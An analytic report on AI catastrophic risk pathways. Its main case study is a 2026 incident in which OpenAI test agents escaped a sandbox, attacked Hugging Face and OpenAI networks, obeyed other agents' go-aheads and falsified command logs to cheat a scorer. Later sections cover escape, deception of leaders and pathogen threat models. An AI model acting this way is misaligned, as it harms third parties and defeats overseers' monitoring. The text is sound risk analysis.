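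Security staff already seem to be under this kind of pressure. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) describes an "avalanche of software patches" and so many AI-driven attacks that firms specialising in emergencies turn customers away. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The headline summary of NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes old weaknesses left open to "tech on the cheap". The agency was also asking for more investment, and its warning is a forecast, so it gives little indication of how bad such attacks would be.

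An unaligned AI could exploit the same security flaws that criminals do. Most ways of gaining power depend on other people's cooperation, but hacking into a system needs only a computer and a network connection. The AI could use stolen money to buy computing power and run more copies of itself, and stolen accounts would let it act in other people's names. In July, OpenAI's agents sought access merely to pass a test.

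### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. In each one, an agent has to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to learn what its models can do, so it ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Many had no chance of succeeding honestly, since the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

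On 8 July, an agent given an impossible exercise left a message asking for help in a software store that the sandboxes shared. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

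The agents soon found a trick that produced the hidden code for any exercise. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got the code, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked in order to fool it. Hugging Face hosts datasets for AI researchers, and the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet, and the next day hundreds of agents joined an attack on the company.

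About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a figure OpenAI accepted as accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They exploited previously unknown flaws, ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. None of this improved their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got the code.

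Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. By then, agents had spent most of a week attacking OpenAI's internal networks as well. They gained full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two attacks on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

### Why it was also a failure of alignment

The agents used familiar cyberattack methods, entering a company's servers with leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws. But nobody had chosen the target or told them to attack it. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only one specified flaw in the practice program, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack although they realised it was out of scope and unethical. Because the agents knew this, the attack fits Google DeepMind's narrow definition of misalignment much better than the incidents in which Anthropic's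 models believed they were in a simulation.

OpenAI traces the behaviour largely to training. During one training run, the model behind most of the attack probed its surroundings more and more for ways to cheat, and training rewarded some of this. It rarely gave up on a task, even an impossible one. OpenAI had also trained agents to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes they carried this habit over to tasks where they were meant to work alone.

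The agents were also too ready to take orders from each other. One stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. A few agents refused outright, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly joined in.

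Some agents stopped working on their own exercises to collect access and credentials for what they called the "swarm". Others risked failing theirs to gain information for the group. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, since access was useful to agents with many different tasks. But the agents wanted it to cheat on a test. Their activity on Hugging Face dropped after it had revealed little about the scorer and many runs had ended. There is no sign that they planned to keep what they had gained.

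The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that model, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

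### What OpenAI changed and why California sued

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It paused some training and began requiring automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task turns out to be impossible.

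OpenAI already had monitors of this kind but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Both findings suggest that existing methods could have prevented the attack, which makes it harder to excuse, especially since one team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

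California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the public at large. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he called it one of "80 known incidents".

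OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Singling it out may be unfair, but the industry's knowledge of the problem helps Bonta, because it makes an attack easier to foresee. In OpenAI's favour, it had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents like July's Hugging Face attack and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. One of the July investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get". Investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents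 wrote out their plans openly, but AISI's findings on monitoring suggest that later models may leave a less readable record.

### Stolen models and false records

A company can monitor, correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not a stolen copy. A thief would have little reason to keep the surrounding safeguards, and the 100-fold difference that OpenAI measured shows how much can depend on them. The thief also might not know that the model was misaligned. Research models that a company never meant to release are a particular worry, and OpenAI quarantined the weights of the one behind most of the July attack.

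The added harm from stealing an AI model depends partly on how capable the free, downloadable models are. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar hacking ability soon. If they are six months behind, a thief gains a six-month head start. That could still be serious, because defenders need the time to fix vulnerabilities that the newest models can exploit.

The July attack showed that AI agents can get deep into a leading AI company's systems. The agents took over a research cluster and used it to reach cloud secrets, the passwords and keys that protect online services. OpenAI has since been tightening access to its models' weights. But the agents started inside OpenAI's own test system, so the attack is weaker evidence that an outsider could steal a frontier model.

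Intruders could also corrupt the evidence that developers use to judge a model. Someone with access to training data could add examples that teach a model to misbehave only when it sees a certain cue, and tests without the cue would miss this. In July the agents tampered with the evidence themselves. They worked out how to make the record show one command while they ran another, and Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

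All of those entries were small, obvious trials, though the researchers acknowledged that they might have missed subtler falsification. The entries were meant to fool the automatic scorer, and the agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning. But the same skill could hide misalignment from people. If a model misbehaved in 50 of 1,000 test runs and falsified the records of 40 of those runs, its developer would see a failure rate of 1% instead of 5%, and might release a model that it should have held back.

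### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption keeps messages and payments private, and related methods prove that a software update comes from its maker. Much of this relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as recovering two huge prime numbers from their product.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations will have to replace the affected methods, which takes much longer than installing a patch.

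Officials had begun to warn about this a few days earlier. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to the new standards. British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster move (Kovacs 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Bitcoin still plunged that week, and a US official said that people did not have to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026, *The world is not ending*).

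Data can be at risk long before anyone is able to read it. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted communications, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, and they could decrypt these later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to replace the old encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break it. Some secrets will come out too early if:

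$$x + y > z$$

A foreign ministry might need to keep its cables secret for 10 years and take 4 years to change its encryption. If attackers can break the old encryption 8 years from now, they can read a cable sent just before the change only 4 years after it was sent, 6 years too soon. Many organisations based their guesses about *z*, the time until attackers can break the encryption, on progress in quantum computers. AI can now shorten that time by finding new mathematics, with little warning. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own change of encryption forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, while Britain has kept its 2030 target for the highest-priority systems.

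Neither company has suggested that its models misused these discoveries. But the July agents, which also included an unreleased research model, escaped from a sandbox. An escaped agent that knew how to break common encryption might be able to read the messages of the people trying to stop it, depending on which algorithms are weak. Both companies say they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to their internal models as well as their commercial ones.

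### How a failure could spread

LEAP's forecasters most often expected a serious AI-driven disaster to begin with a cyberattack or an error in critical infrastructure. Power grids show how one failure can cause others. Suppose three lines supply a city, each carrying 80 units of electricity and able to carry 100. If one fails, the other two have to carry 120 each, so they shut down as well. If each line had been carrying only 60 units, the remaining two would have carried 90 each and kept working. A long blackout also stops water pumps, card payments and phone masts, and engineers need phones to coordinate repairs. Shops and fuel suppliers struggle without payments, even where the power is back.

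A blackout of this kind usually stops at the edge of the grid. To spread worldwide, an attack would have to hit something that countries share, such as an operating system, a cloud service or a payment network.

| Event | Cause | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | Attack | About 225,000 customers without power for several hours |
| Dyn, an internet address service, 2016 | Attack | Reddit, Spotify and other sites out of reach |
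| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | Attack | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries |
| CrowdStrike security update, 2024 | Faulty update | About 8.5 million computers crashed |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | No sign of an attack | More than 450 million users without email |

The two incidents with the greatest reach were not attacks. In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, Whittaker (2026) recalls only a handful of cyberattacks felt across the global web in more than a decade of reporting, and attributes recent outages to decades of underinvestment.

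The Microsoft failure was one of several that November. Others hit JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration, where the fault halted flights across the United States. The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or the work of criminals. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an indirect link with AI, in which organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and hurried patches can cause new faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. Former security officials gave a similar warning in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

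Installing patches faster could cause more outages. If one patch in 1,000 causes an outage, a company that installs 120 a month can expect an outage about every eight months. At 300 a month, it can expect one about every three months. If staff also skip tests to keep up and the failure rate doubles, the average gap between outages falls to less than two months.

None of these events came close to a global catastrophe. An infrastructure failure would probably have to cut off power, clean water and food in many countries for months to kill a tenth of humanity. Engineers in Ukraine restored power within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. An AI that kept attacking during repairs, or that destroyed equipment that takes a year to replace, could make recovery much harder, but nobody has seen an attack like that on a large scale. A cyberattack might kill more people by setting off another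 danger, for example by feeding false data to nuclear warning systems.

### Whether defenders can keep up

AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents detected and stopped the activity on the company's servers in July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. This is only partly reassuring, because by then the attackers had been inside for days and the attack had already weakened when many of their runs ended.

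Attackers need only one open flaw, whereas defenders have to deal with all of them. Let *n* be the number of flaws in a system, *a* the chance that attackers find any particular flaw, and *d* the chance that defenders have repaired it in time. If the flaws are independent, the chance of a successful attack is:

$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - a(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If a system has 100 flaws, and attackers have a 5% chance of finding each one and defenders a 90% chance of repairing it in time, an attack has a 39% chance of success. If AI raises the chance of repair to 99%, the attack's chance of success falls to about 5%. But if AI also makes attackers ten times as likely to find each flaw, it returns to 39%. The outcome therefore depends on who gets the better AI first and how quickly repairs reach the machines that need them.

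Defenders have some advantages. AI companies can test a model before release and warn those at risk, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the flaws in encryption. Their joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that devices with automatic updates will get it without their owners doing anything. Old industrial equipment is much harder to protect, and the NSA warns that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

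No cyberattack has caused mass deaths. This is evidence that such harm is difficult to cause, but it also reflects what human attackers want. Criminals want a ransom from victims who can still pay, and governments fear retaliation. An unaligned AI might have neither reason to hold back, but for now it would still have a reason to avoid destroying the power grids and data centres it depends on.

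## Links with nuclear war and engineered pandemics

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any cyberattack has, and AI could make either one more likely. Most of the ways AI could lead to nuclear war don't require misalignment, only a faulty warning or a leader's rushed decision. Similarly, a person could start a pandemic with help from an obedient AI. Misalignment adds to the danger because an unaligned system might lack the reasons states have had for restraint.

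The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes worst cases for both nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The federation held workshops with more than 300 people and treats its scenarios as stress tests, without estimating how likely they are. It concludes that AI is not yet creating new categories of harm, but is making existing harms faster and easier to cause with less skill, and is tying software more closely to physical events. The Future of Life Institute funded this work too.

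The federation thinks AI is unlikely to help terrorists build an advanced nuclear weapon soon. Its worst nuclear case for terrorists is that AI could help them plan an attack with radioactive material, which might cause panic and economic damage even if few people died, but would fall well short of a global catastrophe. For states, its worst case is an error or manipulation in a warning system during a crisis.

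### False alarms and trusting officers

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. The system used no machine learning, but Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted it.

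AI might recognise a real missile launch sooner than older software does. But there are no records of real nuclear missile attacks to train it on, and it can be hard to trace how it reached its conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists adds that officers might mistake a fault in their own system for a hostile act.

Even a very accurate system gives mostly false alarms if attacks are extremely rare. Suppose it detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

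$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.01$$

In a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100. The same alarm would then make them about 91% sure of an attack, so a false alarm is most dangerous when leaders already expect war.

The main protection is a person who questions the alarm, as Petrov did. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, weakens that protection. If officers catch 90% of false alarms while they are wary of a system but only 50% once they rely on it, five times as many get through. A new system would have to produce a fifth as many false alarms to keep the number that get through the same. Horowitz expects overconfidence early in a technology's life, when enthusiasm exceeds performance. Later, people may trust a good system too little.

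### Less time to decide

Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. If a warning comes 20 minutes before impact, cutting the analysis from 10 minutes to 2 leaves a president 18 minutes instead of 10. That gain disappears if faster missiles cut the warning to 12 minutes. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* reports that Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons both shorten the time between detecting a launch and responding. The gain also disappears if commanders respond to faster analysis by striking sooner, which they may do if they fear they will lose the advantage by waiting.

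Kennedy's advisers met for 43 recorded hours during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may instead choose from a list of algorithm-generated responses, and that the list could omit a creative way to avoid war.

Conventional fighting can also set off a nuclear crisis. An AI system might target a command post without detecting that nuclear forces also use it, and the enemy could mistake the strike for an attempt to disable its nuclear forces. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons in its 2025 war with Pakistan. That war ended without nuclear use, so such strikes do not always lead to nuclear retaliation, but one case is weak evidence of what would happen in a longer war.

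### Finding hidden weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Submarines and missiles on trucks provide it because an enemy cannot find them all. AI could weaken this capability by combining data from many sensors to track submarines, or by recognising patterns in how missile launchers move.

A disarming strike would still have to find and destroy almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. If the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%, and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* adds that the ocean is vast and noisy, and that states can protect mobile missiles with decoys, tunnels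 and movement at night.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* is less reassuring. It argues that a state with a large lead in AI would not need a perfect strike, because missile defences could stop some of the surviving weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, accepts that a large technological lead might make a first strike possible but doubts that an attacker could be certain enough to risk one. That doubt seems right for a cautious government, which would be risking its country on methods never tried in war.

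Fear of the technology could do damage even if the technology did not work. A state that suspected a rival could locate its nuclear weapons might let local commanders launch them, or plan to launch at the first warning, which would make false alarms more dangerous. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation. On most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Horowitz expects that the less states trust their ability to retaliate, the more such risks they will take with AI. A state might also sabotage a rival's AI programme before the rival could gain a decisive lead.

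### Deceiving leaders

The Irregular Warfare Center reports that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated in the hours after India struck Pakistan on 10 May 2025. Anyone with an obedient AI can make such a recording, but an unaligned system inside military networks could do more, such as altering sensor data or forging orders. The Federation of American Scientists compares such a system to a disloyal employee, who already has trusted access and knows how the organisation works. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed some of the necessary skills when they broke into networks and falsified records, although they were only trying to raise a test score.

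It is less clear why an AI would want a nuclear war, which would destroy the power stations and chip factories it depends on. A false crisis might serve it better by keeping governments busy with one another while it gained resources, but that crisis could escalate. Governments would have few ways to deter an escaped AI with copies in many countries, because it would have no capital city to threaten. Deterrence and crisis talks also depend on having an opponent that people can identify, reassure and bargain with.

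| Pathway to nuclear war | What has to go wrong | Is misalignment necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A system errs and officers believe it | No |
| Less time to decide | Leaders act before they can check | No |
| Search for hidden weapons | A state thinks it can disarm a rival, or fears that a rival can disarm it | No |
| Deception by people | Someone uses AI to forge a message or hide an attack | No |
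| Deception by an AI | A system misleads leaders for its own ends | Yes |

Only the last pathway requires misalignment, but misalignment could worsen the others. For example, an AI adviser that had learned to please its users might confirm a general's suspicions instead of questioning them.

### Language models in simulated crises

Payne, of King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

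At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always under a deadline. In two of the three, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which an accident escalated to all-out war. Threats were usually ineffective, with opponents de-escalating after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model gave way or withdrew, even when losing.

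GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them to the other models, but when a game had a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75% of the time. A safety test without a deadline would have missed this escalation. Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at high levels it went further than it had signalled in 60% of cases, so its earlier consistency misled its opponents.

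Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. They tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of which concerned escalation. They varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts and ran each prompt five times on every model, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

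Much of the difference could come from repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both sides chose each turn, making about 32 choices per game. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98<sup>32</sup>, or about 48%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of Payne's games, in which opponents answered force with force, accidents made things worse and some leaders had instructions to take risks. A real crisis also involves repeated choices, so a low rate of nuclear use in single answers could still mean a substantial risk over a whole crisis.

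The answers in the larger study were also inconsistent, which an official who asked only once would not see. All five attempts agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some differences may be appropriate.

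Neither study shows that AI would start a war. The models had no launch authority, newer ones have since replaced them, and neither study had human players for comparison. In an earlier war game, language models controlled eight simulated countries for 14 days and also escalated suddenly, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Together, the results are a good reason not to rely on a model's advice in a nuclear crisis. They are weaker evidence about misalignment, because a model that escalates in a game may be playing its part as instructed.

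### What nuclear states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, some more firmly than others, that humans will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association collects their statements in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | Statement |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (reaffirmed in 2026) |
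| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions (2022, with Britain and the United States) |
| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States) |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons (2026) |
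| India | Nuclear decisions will remain under human control (2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports human control of nuclear use and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

Israel and North Korea do not appear in the collection. The promises rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but offer less protection against the other pathways. A human "in the loop" must authorise an action before it happens, while one "on the loop" can only step in to stop it. Petrov was in the loop in 1983, and would still have been if he had believed the false alarm. The American and French wording goes further because it also covers the information behind a decision. But the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) found that states had not yet clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

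After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

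### How AI could lower the skill needed for a pandemic

Very few people both could and would start a pandemic on purpose. If 10,000 people had the ability and one person in a million would use it, the expected number of attackers would be 0.01. If AI gave the same ability to a million people, the expected number would rise to 1. The danger therefore depends largely on how far AI can replace training and experience.

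AI can explain research, suggest designs and help with planning. In the Federation of American Scientists' worst case, these abilities shorten the path from an idea to a harmful biological agent so much that health authorities cannot detect the outbreak, trace its source and respond in time. They might not realise at first that someone had caused it.

The federation also says that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill normally learned in a laboratory, which no written answer can supply. A hypothetical plot with five stages, each with a 70% chance of success, has a 17% chance of succeeding overall. If AI raised the chance of success to 95% at two purely intellectual stages, the overall chance would rise to 31%, and even perfect advice on those stages would raise it only to 34%. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological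 weapons in the 1990s failed.

### Trials with novices

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested how much AI helps with the physical work. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together stood in for making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five).

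The trial found a much smaller effect than test scores would have suggested, evidently because answering questions about a failed experiment differs from carrying out an experiment. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it about seven times in ten. The AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller measures, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls a positive trend. The trend is only suggestive, because the same people did all the tasks and the measures were therefore not independent. If they had been independent and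 AI had made no difference, a result this favorable to the AI group would have occurred about once in 7,000 trials.

AI helped much more with biology tasks done on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that, despite the models' safeguards, novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet on tasks relevant to biosecurity, and sometimes outperformed experts. Together, the trials suggest that AI had made up for a lack of knowledge far more than for a lack of practical skill.

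That may not remain true. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since. Robotic laboratories could also do some of the manual work. Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices, since they already have the practical skill and might need help only with an unfamiliar part of the subject.

### Why an unaligned AI might use a pathogen

A state that released a contagious disease would endanger its own people. Vaccinating them first could reveal the plan, and any state that traced the attack might retaliate. Most states have also renounced biological weapons by treaty. These reasons make such a weapon unattractive to governments that want to survive and stay in power, though they do not stop everyone.

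An unaligned AI cannot catch a disease, and it would have no population to protect. If people were the main obstacle to its goal, a pathogen would weaken them and, unlike a nuclear war, leave machines and buildings intact. Retaliation would also be difficult if nobody could tell where the disease came from or where the AI was running.

But an AI that still depended on people would have reason to delay releasing a pathogen, and it would need people or automated laboratories to make one. It could pay or deceive workers, but any of them might notice something wrong. Threatening to release the pathogen might also be more useful to the AI than releasing it, because living people can obey orders.

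This pathway is therefore more plausible for a future system that controls robots and laboratories than for the agents of 2026. RAND's researchers doubted that disease alone could kill everyone, but a pandemic could kill far fewer people and still be a global catastrophe.

### Safeguards and protective uses of AI

The existing obstacles are substantial. AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many firms that make DNA to order check what their customers are ordering. Neither safeguard is complete, and Zhang and colleagues' results show this for the models, but an attacker has to get past several safeguards at once. Nuclear forces have their own checks, and armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that this slow adoption gives diplomats more time than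 the pace of AI research suggests, because agreements would concern what armed forces actually use.

Diplomats have made little progress elsewhere in nuclear arms control. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. Perry World House suggests that worry about AI could lead to progress. Kimball proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, along with regular reports from armed forces on how they use AI in nuclear operations.

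AI could also help to check that states keep such agreements. Software that recognises missile launchers in satellite images could help inspectors count them for a treaty, though it could also help an attacker target them. A good warning system could prevent a war by showing that a suspected attack was only a flock of birds or a weather rocket. These benefits depend on leaders knowing how often the system errs, and on states accepting enough inspection to build trust without exposing every weapon.

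AI has a clearer benefit in disease surveillance, where it can search hospital records and sewage samples for unusual patterns. This works against natural diseases as well as engineered ones. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak three weeks sooner means facing one eighth as many cases. AI could also speed up vaccine design, but design was not the slowest step in the Covid-19 pandemic. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after trials. Faster design will save few lives unless testing and manufacturing speed up too.

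## Links with the failure of international governance

A safeguard in one country gives little protection if another country builds the dangerous system anyway. This problem is acute for frontier AI because safety work takes time, and a rival can use that time to get ahead. Weak cooperation between states therefore makes unaligned AI more likely, even if every government would prefer that all countries develop AI carefully. AI can also damage the institutions that would have to negotiate and enforce any limits. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but no treaty restricted how powerful an AI system either could build.

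### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

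A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both begin at 80% safety. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. The extra point is worth 0.8 of a point, because 80% of wins succeed. The cut costs half a point, because the added danger matters only in the half of cases where that team wins. Cutting pays, and the other team reasons in the same way. They stop at 50% safety, where gain and cost are equal, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With *n* teams, the general result is:

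$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad P(\text{disaster}) = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en} \qquad \text{if } \mu < en$$

If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety.

Both teams would gain from an agreement. At 50% safety, each has a 25% chance of winning with an AI that works. At 100% safety, each would have a 50% chance. But a team that secretly dropped to 80% safety while its rival kept the agreement would win 68% of the time, and would win with an AI that works about 54% of the time. Each team therefore has a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

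### Rivals, hostility and knowledge

The formulas for three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

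More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. One of five equal teams has only a 20% chance of winning, so it gives less weight to the danger of its own AI, while cutting safety improves its odds as much as it would with fewer rivals. Hostility between teams makes losing worse. When *μ* is higher, skill matters more than risk-taking, so teams gain less by cutting safety.

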